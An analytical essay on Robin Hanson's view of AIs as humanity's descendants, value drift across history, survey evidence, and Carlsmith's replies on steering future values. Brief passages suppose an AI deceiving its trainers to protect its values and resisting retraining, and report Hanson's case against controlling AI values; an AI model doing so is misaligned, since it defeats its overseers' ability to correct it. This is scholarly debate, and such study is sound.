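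In his 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson wrote that AIs were still at least decades from being able to replace people in most job tasks. He may have allowed too much time, at least for software. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about one hour, with a 50% success rate. The tasks were largely software work. METR also found that the length of task models could complete at this rate had been doubling about every seven months. Even at that pace, it would reach a 40-hour working week in a little over three years. Most jobs also involve other kinds of work, so we cannot tell from this trend when AI could do them.

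Change within a few years would weaken the comparison with grandchildren. Most people know their children for twenty years before depending on them, and by the time a grandchild runs anything important, the grandparents are old or dead. AI descendants may take over much of the world's work while the people who built them are still in mid-career and unsure what values the machines have. Hanson foresaw in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that fast change might bring more powerful descendants into conflict with people still living. He took this as a reason to worry about human descendants as well, but it is equally a reason to be more careful about whichever descendants arrive first.

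### The heir who squanders a legacy

According to Lantz, Hanson told Mowshowitz that he would not care very much if people failed to control how AIs behaved in the long run. He saw the AIs as his descendants, who would inherit a civilisation as grandchildren inherit a house. Grandchildren may ignore instructions about what to do with it. He thought that the more someone identifies with her heirs, the more she will want them to have the power to do as they like.

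Mowshowitz took up the example, saying that he might be sad if a grandchild squandered the fortune he had left them. In a bad enough case, he might wish that the grandchild had never been born and that he had burned the fortune himself. There is a wide range between these reactions, and he asked how bad things would have to be before Hanson wished that nobody had built AI.

Hanson's test was whether he would rather humanity had lived for some further number of years without AI and then died out. He did not say how many years, though the number largely determines how strict the test is. Descendants would have to achieve much more to be preferable to a million good years of human life than to one more century. For Hanson the test is probably easy to pass, because he expects a civilisation that controls its descendants to stay in the solar system and slowly decay.

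Mowshowitz asked Hanson for a plausible case that would fail, and suggested the paperclip maximiser. Hanson said he found such judgements very hard to make. When pressed, he conceded that he would be rather disappointed if the heirs produced only a vast uniformity with no complexity, though he didn't expect this. The universe already looks like that to him, and he hopes for something better. He would find it interesting if the AIs made something with many complicated, interacting parts.

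Hanson therefore has a standard that a future could fail, although he holds it loosely. This moves him away from endorsing descendants "whatever they value". But complexity is an odd standard. Bostrom's uninhabited society would meet it, because it is full of intricate systems in which nobody is conscious, while a village whose people lived happily and simply for a million years might do badly. People who admire the complexity of rainforests and cities do so partly because of the creatures that live in them.

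A commenter on *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suspected that Hanson was imagining AIs whose beliefs, values and ways of thinking differ from ours, while many of his opponents were imagining something closer to grey goo or to automated factories that build self-driving cars for nobody. Grey goo is a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that do nothing but copy themselves. If the future looked like that, no one would inherit the fortune, not even a wasteful grandchild.

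The example of the grandchild also assumes that she already exists. Her grandfather may be obliged to accept how she spends his money, because she is a person with a life of her own and her existence cannot be undone. Nobody has that relationship with an AI that has not been built yet. The choice at this stage is more like deciding whether to have a child or whom to name in a will, and people may reasonably be more selective in those decisions than in loving the children they already have. A man who leaves his house to an irresponsible heir also gives up only his own property, whereas anyone who creates an heir to civilisation gives away what other people had hoped to leave to their own grandchildren.

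### Whose successors they would be

Hanson defines kinship by information, so an heir is anyone who carries enough of it onward. The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson gave a different account in *The Ethics of Intergenerational Relationships* (2017), where she defended what she called a relational approach. On this view, people have obligations to later generations because those generations are their descendants or successors, not because of any qualities they will have. She looked for the source of these obligations in parents' concern for their children, communities' wish to hand on a heritage, and the relation between citizens of a state that outlives them all.

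Thompson's earlier book, *Intergenerational Justice* (2009), explains how such a relation can bind people who never meet. Many people have what she calls lifetime-transcending interests, which are interests in what happens after they die. For example, a scholar may want her library kept together, or a reformer may want his reform to last. Because they expect their successors to take these wishes seriously, fairness requires them to take their predecessors' wishes seriously too, and to help maintain the institutions through which one generation can answer to another.

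Thompson was writing about people, but her account can help us judge the claim that AIs are ours. In one way it supports Hanson. An immigrant who becomes a citizen shares in the country's debts and promises without having the founders' DNA, and an adopted daughter is fully a daughter. If common membership is what matters, AIs can be ours even though they are made of silicon.

In another way the account requires more than he offers. An army that sacks a city and carries off its library may learn everything in the books, but its soldiers could become the citizens' successors only by also taking on the city's obligations. Training on human writing likewise gives an AI knowledge, but to be a successor in Thompson's sense, it would also have to recognise some claims that earlier people have on it. For example, it would have to keep a promise made to someone who has since died, even when it would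 benefit from breaking it.

A descendant would not have to obey its ancestors' every wish. Citizens can repeal their ancestors' laws and remain citizens, and a daughter who gives up her mother's religion is still her daughter. The piano teacher's great-grandchildren would disappoint her, but they are still her descendants on either account. If they closed her old music school, they would at least owe it to her memory to give a reason.

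But a person can owe her successors a lot without endorsing what they do. A murderer's mother may visit him in prison every week and pay for his lawyer because he is her son, and still think that what he did was terrible. If AIs turned out to be our successors, people might owe them education, a fair hearing and a decent start in life, but providing these would not mean approving of whatever the AIs came to value. A duty to treat existing children well also would not give anyone a duty to have more.

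## 2023 to 2024: how far human values have already changed

Hanson complains that people judge AIs more strictly than they judge grandchildren. He bases this partly on the claim, which Alexander had granted in 2016, that the values of people alive today would have horrified their ancestors.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson forecasts that future people will not share our values even without AI. His forecast depends on three assumptions: that culture can mould people in very different ways, as anthropologists have found; that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy; and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. According to Lantz's paraphrase of the 2023 conversations, Hanson estimated that 20,000 years ago the economy took about 250,000 years to double, a few centuries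 ago it took about 1,000 years, and now it takes about 15.

### From foragers to farmers and partly back

Hanson's main example is the shift from foraging to farming. *Staying Like Foragers* quotes a description of human life before about 12,000 years ago, when there were no social classes and everyone took part in group decisions. Farming rewarded different attitudes, and societies grew more hierarchical for more than 5,000 years. Since the industrial revolution, people have become rich enough to drop some farming habits. Hanson told Grace that people are now "hyper-farmers" at work, where they accept rank and orders, and foragers at home, where they favour travel, art, democracy and promiscuity.

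The historian Ian Morris gives a similar account in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), which traces long-term changes in values to how people obtain energy. According to the Commonwealth Club's summary of a talk he gave that year, foragers did better if they valued equality but were ready to settle problems violently, while farming favoured people who valued hierarchy. Morris holds that most people today approve of democracy and gender equality and disapprove of violence and wealth inequality, and that most people in the 10,000 years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite.

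Mowshowitz asked Hanson which changes the ancients would still reject after thinking them over. Hanson replied that people no longer worship the ancients' gods, respect family lineages or defer to their elders. They now talk back to authority, indulge themselves, care more about romance than about devotion to family, and are more promiscuous. Many ancients would also dislike how people today command and destroy nature.

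This list shows that commitments people once organised their lives around can disappear. The partial return to forager ways is harder to interpret. Hanson says these ways feel more natural. If so, some forager inclinations survived about four hundred generations of farming and reappeared once people were rich enough to act on them. Human values may therefore tend to return to a centre, at least while people keep the same kind of brain.

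### Changed means and lasting ends

Grace doubted that human values had changed so much. She thought that instrumental values change a lot, but that a core beneath them, such as the experience of happiness, has changed much less. For example, she enjoys broccoli and would not mind enjoying some other food instead, but she would mind no longer enjoying food at all. Hanson answered that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with people today. That may be true, but an ancient soldier who thought happiness a poor aim in life could still enjoy his dinner and miss his friends.

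Mowshowitz thought that most ancients, after a temporary shock, would like much of the modern world. They would immediately approve of longer lives, less disease and better houses, and on reflection would accept most modern attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. He said that most of the commitments on Hanson's list had been necessary for prosperity and social order. For example, people worshipped Apollo for practical reasons and would not mind stopping if they learned that those reasons no longer applied. Hanson replied that most people do not think of their attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to anything. Some worshippers surely did bargain with Apollo, but others may have loved him, and for them good harvests would not make up for the end of his worship.

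Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine, though not very happy, with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson asked whether most random futures should then be good too, since most random pasts were. Mowshowitz thought not, because he believed particular features of biological humans had made the past tolerable.

Like Grace, Hanson expects some things to last, but for a different reason. He told Aaronson that laughter, anger, love, law and language exist because they do something useful, so some version of each should survive, though future people may not laugh or love quite as we do. This reasoning doesn't apply to "spandrels", values that arose as by-products of evolution and have no function of their own. When he asked Grace whether she feared losing any of these, she suggested enjoyment and consciousness. Hanson said there was little to say about consciousness,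 because nobody would ever see physical proof of it. His reasoning may therefore not cover what Grace most wants to keep.

### Choosing a level of description

How much values have changed depends on how broadly one describes them. Hanson gave Grace a series of increasingly broad descriptions of what a person might value, from a song to hip hop to music to anything complex, skilful and enjoyable. The same approach applies to past values as well as future ones. Almost nobody alive shares an ancient Athenian's love of a certain hymn to Apollo, but nearly everyone shares his love of music.

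Suppose that a culture has ten genres of music with ten songs in each, and that every song has a 10% chance of still having admirers in a thousand years, independently of the others. A genre survives if at least one of its songs does, and music survives if any song does:

P(a genre survives) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

P(music survives) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997

Over the thousand years, the culture loses on average 90% of its songs and 35% of its genres, but it almost certainly keeps music. A historian could describe this as a near-total loss if they counted songs, or as no loss if they considered only whether music survived.

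Anyone who compares the past with the future should therefore describe both at the same level of generality. Hanson describes past change narrowly, as the loss of particular gods and family customs, but in Quillette he describes what AIs will inherit broadly, as awe, love, music and law. The ancients had all of these, so people today are not very strange descendants on the broad description. They are strange on the narrow one, but by that standard AIs may not carry on much of what people now care about either. His opponents can make the reverse mistake if they say that the ancients loved their children just as we do and then require AIs to love in exactly the human way. Hanson can still argue at either level that human and artificial descendants deserve the same test.

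In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, a May 2023 post, Hanson explains why he finds it so hard to choose a level. People's values are detailed enough for the situations they usually face, but give little guidance in very strange ones. To extend her values, a person must decide which of the influences that formed her to embrace and which to reject as random errors. At one extreme, she could embrace every accident that ever affected her choices. At the other, she could see herself as a product of natural selection whose core aim is to keep winning, and reject everything about herself that won't help her descendants to be selected. Hanson finds no satisfactory principle for stopping between these extremes. He leans towards the second because he finds the first hard to accept.

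One commenter tests the second extreme with a choice between two futures. In one, your descendants have become mindless, mouse-like rodents that thrive across the galaxy on the ships of aliens who are fond of them. In the other, they are intelligent people, far fewer in number, whom the aliens confine to Earth. The rodents are more successful by the standard of natural selection, but the commenter expects Hanson to prefer the people.

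The lack of an exact stopping point is also a weak reason for going to an extreme. Nobody can name the day a girl becomes a woman, but that does not mean she was an adult at birth or will be a child all her life. The piano teacher can find out roughly what she values by asking what she would accept in its place. She might be delighted if her great-grandchildren took up the violin, wistful if they preferred dancing, and bereft if they cared only for chess problems. As Hanson argues, her answers will become less certain as the substitutes become stranger, but she may still mind even when she is unsure how much.

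### How many ends people have

Grace's reply depends on distinguishing ends from means. The blogger Peter McCluskey tried to do this in *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023) and found far fewer ends than most people think they have. He argues that people want wealth, prestige, dominance, safety and health largely because they value their own power to get things done, and that selfishness explains many motives they present as noble. The distinction can be unclear, as it is with sex. Natural selection produced sexual desire as a means of spreading genes, yet people often treat sex as an end, and McCluskey suspects that whether they do depends partly on their culture. He concludes that almost all the values that set humans apart from other species are instrumental.

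If he is right, most historical change has been in means, as Grace said, but the ends that have lasted are ones that people share with simpler animals. Few people who worry about the future would find this reassuring, because a future could preserve all of those ends and still lose music, philosophy and jokes.

McCluskey's argument also gives too much weight to where a desire came from. People may have evolved to want friends because allies were useful. But if a woman knows that an old friend can never do anything for her again, and still wants to see him, she values friendship for its own sake.

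McCluskey is unsure which of his wishes about descendants are ends in themselves. He thinks people tend to overestimate how many of their goals are ends, so he tries to move a little towards Hanson's view, for instance by being more accepting of uploads that would preserve him imperfectly. He does not extend this acceptance to AIs whose makers chose values that were easy to implement for that reason, and he refuses to count those AIs as descendants.

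### Forty years of survey answers

Surveys provide direct evidence of what people in recent decades say they value. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves of the survey, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each country. For each wave, they calculated the standard deviation of these averages to measure how far apart the countries were.

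Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first wave and the last, the standard deviation across countries rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The survey added countries over the years, but the result also held among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves. Divergence on the fastest-changing questions came mostly in the first five waves, then levelled off.

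Values can change without diverging. If every country's average had risen by 0.3, values would have changed a great deal, but the standard deviation would have stayed the same. Some of the movement has been in a common direction. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an earlier analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011.

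Economic growth alone does not determine how far or in which direction values change. Income per person roughly doubled in both Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020. Over about the same period, the share of people who thought it important for children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, proposes that wealth sometimes helps people express values they already had. He calculates that variation between countries rose by 28% across all 40 questions. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim of a world monoculture in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025).

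Talhelm also compares Chinese provinces that historically grew rice, which required farmers to cooperate over irrigation, with those that grew wheat. Between 1982 and 2020, the correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations sharing a home, rose from 0.18 to 0.38, even though the rice provinces' economies grew slightly more. Some of that rise could be chance, since there are only about thirty provinces. But if Talhelm is right, people's existing values affect how they respond to new conditions, and those values can persist after the way of life that produced them has ended.

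Other surveys support Grace. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 nations rated ten broad types of value. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually came top, with power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. In 83% of the samples, the ratings correlated at least 0.80 with the worldwide pattern. But *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* found that people in urban Senegal put tradition first in both 2018 and 2022, and that by 2022 universalism and self-direction were among their lowest priorities. The categories are also so broad that a slave owner and an abolitionist could both put benevolence first and disagree about who should receive it.

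Researchers can even disagree about whether the same survey answers show change. Americans ranked 18 terminal values in 1968, 1971, 1974 and 1981, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart found the rankings remarkably stable. Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach (1989), in *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981*, saw dramatic changes in the same data. Equality had fallen more than any other value, although other polls from the period showed large increases in anti-racist attitudes. Someone who looked only at the equality ranking would have missed that Americans were, in some ways, coming to share that ideal.

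Surveys like these provide little evidence about terminal values because they mostly record people's verdicts, not their reasons. With no change in her concern for wives, a woman might have told an interviewer in 1981 that divorce was wrong because it left wives destitute, and told another in 2018 that it was acceptable because wives now earned their own money.

We also can't extrapolate from forty years of answers to millennia. If a country's average answer to some question moves by about 0.1 in each forty-year period, we still can't tell how far it will have moved after fifty such periods, or 2,000 years.

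- If every move is in the same direction, the total is 50 × 0.1 = 5, five times the length of the scale, so the trend must stop long before then.
- If each move is equally likely to be up or down, the typical distance from the starting point is 0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.71, which is most of the scale.
- If the average also loses a fifth of its distance from some centre in each period, it typically stays within about 0.1 / √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.17 of that centre.

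A forty-year record could fit any of these cases. Hanson's view that human values could change to any degree is like the second, and Grace's core of lasting values is like the third. The return to forager ways is some evidence for the third, but it is only one episode, and we have no survey data on values from the Stone Age.

### From change to acceptance

If Hanson is right that human values have changed enormously, anyone who rejects AIs only because their values will differ from hers must also object to future humans. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses this point against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book published that year that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. He replies that, by the same reasoning, we would have to reject any descendants whom selection had changed, since culture makes humans quite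 pliable too. History is also a reason for modesty, because past societies were confident about many things that people now think terrible, and people today are probably making similar mistakes.

None of this shows that every change is acceptable. Human diets have also varied widely, but only among things people can digest. Every past society that Hanson can point to consisted of people who felt pain, raised children and enjoyed one another's company, so history provides no evidence about societies of beings who do none of these things.

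Morris's history also includes changes that many of his readers would regret. If he is right, farming led people to approve of hierarchy and inequality for 10,000 years. Someone who accepts any change in values must regard that change as no worse than the later turn towards democracy and equality. Yet most people who are glad to live now think the later change was an improvement.

Hanson also told Mowshowitz that if our ancestors had foreseen how strange the future would be and had stopped it, we would not be here. That is true, but a person's existence depends on many events she need not approve of. Her great-grandparents may have met because a war drove them both from their homes. She can be glad they met and still think the people who tried to prevent the war were right.

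The philosophers John Danaher and Jeroen Hopster list eight responses to the prospect of future moral revolutions in *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), but do not argue that any of them is right. The same history of changing values is compatible with fatalism, caution and enthusiasm. A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* writes that the fact that human values can change is no argument against the ones he holds now.

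The extent to which human values have already changed may even be a reason to guard them more carefully. If human nature always pulled values back towards a tolerable centre, people could let their descendants' values drift and expect little harm. The more changeable Hanson shows people to be, the less anyone can rely on that pull.

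## 2023 to 2024: whether ancestors may steer the values of their descendants

A woman can teach her values to her children and perhaps her grandchildren. To preserve them for a thousand years, she would need someone to stop every group with other values from outgrowing hers, everywhere and in every generation. Hanson thinks only a strong government over the whole civilisation could do this, and much of his case against steering concerns what such a government would do next.

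*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Overcoming Bias, argues that much stronger global governance is likely within a few centuries, whether or not anyone worries about values. Human organisations have been growing for a long time, from foraging bands that enforced their own norms to countries that enforce many of the same norms as one another. The post predicts that people will then give global governance more to do. Some futurists already want it to manage economic competition, limit population, and stop evolution from eliminating consciousness or changing what descendants care about. Bostrom's singleton would have much the same duties.

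Ships that can reach other stars would threaten all of this. In *Aliens*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson tells his co-host, the philosopher Agnes Callard, that a government could keep control of the solar system but not of colonists who left it at a fraction of the speed of light. If a colony 25 light years away rebelled, the news would take 25 years to reach the capital, and an order would take another 25 to get back. The colonists could change their laws and their values. Some of their descendants might return with better weapons or to use resources that the people at home were saving, and a government that feared this might let nobody leave.

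Such a policy has to work every time, because a single group that escapes and multiplies can undo it. Suppose a government allows only closely supervised colonies, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking free. With 100 colonies, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 5,000, it is more than 99%. A government that took value drift seriously would therefore want very few colonies, or none.

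In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson told Grace that humanity can become either a "quiet" or a "loud" civilisation. A quiet civilisation keeps its descendants from changing much, stays in the solar system and slowly decays. A loud one fills the nearest million galaxies and in about a billion years meets other civilisations that have done the same. Hanson would choose the loud future, even though our descendants in it would be very strange and have very different values.

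### What expansion is worth

Callard wanted a better reason for humanity to expand than "why not?". She described one employee who does his job well, supports his family and enjoys his hobbies, and another who always wants to rise higher and is never satisfied. She asked why humanity should model itself on the second.

Hanson appealed partly to status. He argued that most civilisations probably never expand, and that people would like theirs to be among the winners. People may want that, but their wanting it does not show that the winners have anything worth having. Callard asked whether the argument was a kind of bullying. Hanson also appealed to the number of lives. He said that for the next billion years, the space around us will be either empty or full of descendants who find their lives worth living. Callard objected that alien civilisations would eventually fill the universe with valuable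 lives anyway. Hanson replied that our civilisation could add more.

This argument requires little optimism about the descendants. A million galaxies with a hundred billion stars each contain 10¹⁷ stars. If only one star in 10¹⁵ in the loud future had a society as good as that of a carefully guarded solar system, there would still be 100 such societies, and the loud future would be worth 100 times as much as the guarded solar system.

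But the calculation counts all the other stars as zero. If one star in 10¹⁴ had a society as bad as the guarded one is good, there would be 1,000 such societies, and the total would be −900. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, there may be no good societies to count. The calculation also assumes that a hundred good societies are a hundred times better than one, which not everyone accepts. Hanson's choice looks clear partly because he expects the quiet civilisation to decay, a forecast for which he offers less argument than for the ban on leaving.

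The research organisation Forethought has since suggested a way to expand without giving up control. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026) addresses the worry that distant colonies would live in "galactic anarchy", with no one to enforce contracts or protect property. It proposes superintelligent surveillance on every probe, to enforce the law wherever settlers went. If this worked, there would be an alternative to Hanson's two futures. But the proposal takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only upholds contracts, guards property and defends against attack. Under such a state, the settlers' values could drift without limit. To prevent drift, the system would have to judge the settlers' values by standards that its makers had fixed before launch.

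### Thinking first

A more modest plan is to postpone the biggest decisions. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from extinction, then work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible, such as redesigning human biology. Suggested lengths range from centuries to a million years.

Hanson argues against a long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021). He argues that many small choices push in the same direction and often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a far more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war does. The reflection would also change people's values, because they would get used to a static world of discussion and might come to think it ideal. If ending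 the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might last forever.

These are good objections to stopping all change, but Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. When Grace asked about such a delay, he doubted that it would make much difference in the long run. He noted that the engineers of 1960 did not try to decide what all later computers could be like. If they had spent twenty years thinking before building any, they would probably have learned little, since people learn about many things mainly by making them. This is true of computers, which engineers can scrap and replace, but Ord urges caution because trial and error does not work when the first bad error is final, and giving power to the wrong successors could be such an error.

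Hanson also distrusts what the public would do with the power to choose. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that if people had understood what changes were coming, most would have voted against most of them. He thinks this ignorance has helped progress a lot, and that voters who saw the future clearly might block one change after another until progress ended. Yet in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that central powers to control change worldwide "may be a proposal worth considering". He objects there to singling out AI when the underlying issue is change in general. He thinks steering would sacrifice too much and be unfair to those steered, but he doesn't treat the idea as absurd.

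### The charge of "othering"

Hanson also traces the wish to steer AIs to the overextended instinct he described in *Fertile Factions*. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that few of our ancestors could help descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, so people have no strong instinct to favour distant ones. He argues that strange and powerful AIs therefore frighten people, who look for ways to control them, "such as via genocide, slavery, lobotomy, or mind-control". One commenter replied that people also evolved to fear predators and parasites, and would be right to fear AIs that behaved like them.

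Carlsmith examines the charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (January 2024). He sets aside Hanson's list of cruel methods as too highly charged and asks when it is wrong to fear someone for being different. If Bob likes to murder people and is gaining power, parents may hold their babies close and try to restrain him. Critics of racism usually object that racists overlook something people share, such as their humanity, not that they notice differences. Every moral view must also draw lines somewhere to explain why people may eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves. Whether it is wrong to treat someone as "other" therefore depends on what the difference is.

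Hanson's charge of bias holds only if AIs are no more dangerous than future humans. He defends this premise by arguing that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people hope. Hanson predicts that companies will train AIs to fit human jobs, but Carlsmith thinks he concludes too quickly from this that AIs will share human values.

He takes the claim about future humans more seriously. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much past people would dislike the present if they thought it over. But even if human values did drift into worthlessness, he argues, that would be a reason for more control over the future. Hanson reasons that because people accept drift in human descendants, they should accept it in AIs. But someone who rejects a worthless future run by AIs can just as consistently reject one run by humans.

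People can have more control over their descendants' values without fixing today's opinions in place. Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that people today would endorse on reflection. The piano teacher, for example, could try to ensure that her great-grandchildren can love something and change their minds for good reasons, without insisting that they love the piano.

### Asking the Greeks

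Hanson also appeals to gratitude. We are glad that the ancient Greeks did not replace us with people more like themselves, so perhaps we should show our descendants the same restraint.

Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad that the process that created it did not produce someone with different values instead. If by some horrible mistake we created a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not steered towards a future with less of it. Descendants would be glad whatever they were like, so their gladness gives us no evidence about whether to let them come about. Carlsmith also wonders how hard the Greeks tried to shape later people and how far they succeeded. If they partly succeeded, they deliberately handed down some of the values by which we judge their restraint.

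He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. Aristotle would be glad if, as the traditional view holds, he would have given up his defence of slavery after hearing the arguments. Preventing abolition would then have been a mistake by his own standards, and the Greeks' restraint would have served their own deeper values.

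Hanson cannot easily say this, because he writes in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that reason has had only a modest influence on human values and that he expects this to continue. Carlsmith takes him to be saying that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and also that we should follow their example. On that reading, Hanson is advising us to allow a future that would horrify us even on reflection. He could drop the claim about horror, but he would lose some of his best evidence that values drift a long way, and keeping it suggests that the Greeks should have tried harder to steer their descendants' values.

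Hanson gave Grace a better defence, based on fairness. He asked why we should not let our descendants choose what they become, as we choose who we want to be, and said that our ancestors took the same risk in allowing us to exist. A woman whose parents let her choose her own career should perhaps let her daughter do the same, even if the daughter chooses one she finds pointless. This argument does not depend on the result being good, so Carlsmith's objection does not apply to it. But the mother need not stand by if her daughter plans to become a torturer, and fairness can hardly require anyone to make way for beings who want only suffering. The argument also assumes that the descendants to whom we owe fairness already exist.

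### Choosing who will exist

Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Hanson's talk of brainwashing and lobotomy does not fit this case, because Sally was never created and so had no mind for you to alter.

The example is related to the non-identity problem, which arises because choices about the future often affect who will live as well as how well they live. If a couple wait a month before conceiving, they will have a different child, and the child they would otherwise have had is not worse off, because that child never exists. A large policy changes who meets whom and when, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have been born. Carlsmith notes that people are often glad nobody altered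 the past even slightly, since they might then never have been born. That is another reason to distrust our gratitude to the Greeks, since the same gratitude extends to every accident that led to us.

The boulder example shows that someone can steer values without brainwashing anyone, but not that such steering is always innocent. Someone who pressed a button to create a person who loved being a slave would have done wrong, even though they had brainwashed no one. Much steering of human values, unlike pressing the button, also acts on people whose minds have already formed or are forming. A government that wanted later generations to revere it, for example, would have to work through schools, newspapers and prisons.

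In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith said that people already have norms for changing one another's values, such as favoring rational debate over brainwashing. He thinks these norms should govern how people shape future humans and AIs, although they are harder to justify if there are no objective moral truths. A teacher who corrects a pupil's arithmetic can appeal to facts that don't depend on what she wants. If there are no such facts about morality, people who steer the future are only causing others to want what they themselves want, and Carlsmith admits that this can seem tyrannical.

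Carlsmith finds AI training harder to classify than the boulder. Engineers use gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps. If the model acquires values partway through, later steps change an agent that already exists, as if someone had created Sally and was now editing her into Bill. Carlsmith says in the lecture that developers do things to AIs that would be unacceptable to do to humans. Whether this wrongs the AIs depends on whether they have interests that matter morally. He thinks it plausible that they will at some point.

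In *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to imagine waking up to find that Nazi children were training him, by methods like those used on AIs, to be a good Nazi soldier. Patel would understand what they wanted but would not want it himself. Patel answered that an AI is more like a toddler, who starts out less capable than the children and might grow up to be a Nazi without ever resisting. He also said that he doesn't mind if a book or a new friend changes his values. Carlsmith agreed that developers should hope never to have a clever AI that has very different values and knows they are trying to change those values. But he thought that people accept changes to their values only under fairly specific conditions, and more readily when they learn and grow than when someone intervenes directly on their neurons.

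Patel's answer eases the practical worry that an AI might deceive its trainers to protect its values. It does less to address the moral worry that training might mistreat the AI. If teachers raised a boy to be a contented Nazi, he would not complain about his education, but his contentment would not show that they had treated him well.

### Slightly wrong values

In his next essay, "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith asks how many people would fail the standard that Yudkowsky applies to AIs. He uses "deep atheism" to mean the view that neither nature nor intelligence can be trusted to produce anything good. People who hold this view often add that even slightly wrong values would ruin the future if a powerful enough agent pursued them to the limit.

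Carlsmith traces this fear to extremal Goodhart, the idea that two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices but disagree completely about the best possible arrangement of the universe. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They can work together in a hospital, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of anything that could suffer.

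Small differences in values matter more as people gain power, but how much more depends on what those values are. Suppose ten units of resources go to music and friendship. Ann gives each unit of music a value of 6 and each unit of friendship a value of 4, and Ben does the reverse. If custom requires at least four units of each, Ann chooses six of music and four of friendship. Ben scores this at 48, compared with 52 for his own choice. Without the custom, Ann spends all ten units on music, which Ben scores at 40, compared with 60 for his own choice. His loss rises from a thirteenth of the possible value to a third, but he still gets most of it.

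Now suppose that Ben thinks music and friendship are each worthless without the other, so he multiplies the two amounts. Ann's customary choice scores 6 × 4 = 24, nearly his maximum of 25. Her extreme choice scores 10 × 0 = 0, which is no better for Ben than what a paperclip maximiser would choose.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future that replayed the best experience over and over, or that kept everyone in a pleasant simulation. Yudkowsky counts both as disasters. Carlsmith replies that nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that they would all agree after enough reflection. Humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but no one has shown that these similarities are enough to produce that agreement. Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects early AI minds to be messy, with final goals that depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts, and Carlsmith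 observes that human minds seem much the same.

Carlsmith says that his and Yudkowsky's reasoning, unless something stops it, leads people to fear even their future selves. If only someone with exactly my values can be trusted with the future, then I can't trust the person I'll be after I read a book or fall in love, and I would have to become dictator of the universe immediately. Carlsmith does not believe this, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either.

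He suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent with total control. People have never all had the same values. They live together partly because laws, rivals and limited power mean that they seldom find out what their neighbours would do with total control. Dividing control can help a lot, as the example of Ann and Ben shows. If each controls five units, Ann spends hers on music and Ben spends his on friendship. Even on the multiplying scale, Ben then gets his maximum of 25.

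But Ben does well only because Ann wants something he also values. A balance of power among AIs that wanted staples and AIs that wanted drawing pins would leave Ann and Ben with nothing. Carlsmith therefore thinks that those who care about good things need enough power to protect them, but not all of it. One reader of the essay objected to a cruder version of the fear, that every powerful newcomer with different values makes things worse for those already here. If that were so, each person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, because they would have a larger share of the power. The reader doubted this, since other people are useful as well as powerful, but conceded that AIs might be different if they were warlike or united against humans.

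### Living alongside other values

In the later essays of his series, which he summarised at Stanford, Carlsmith recommends several kinds of restraint. One is niceness, which means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. Another is the liberal habit of respecting boundaries. For example, your neighbour may use his garden for a dull hobby even if you can think of better uses for it, because the garden is his, but he may not torture anyone there.

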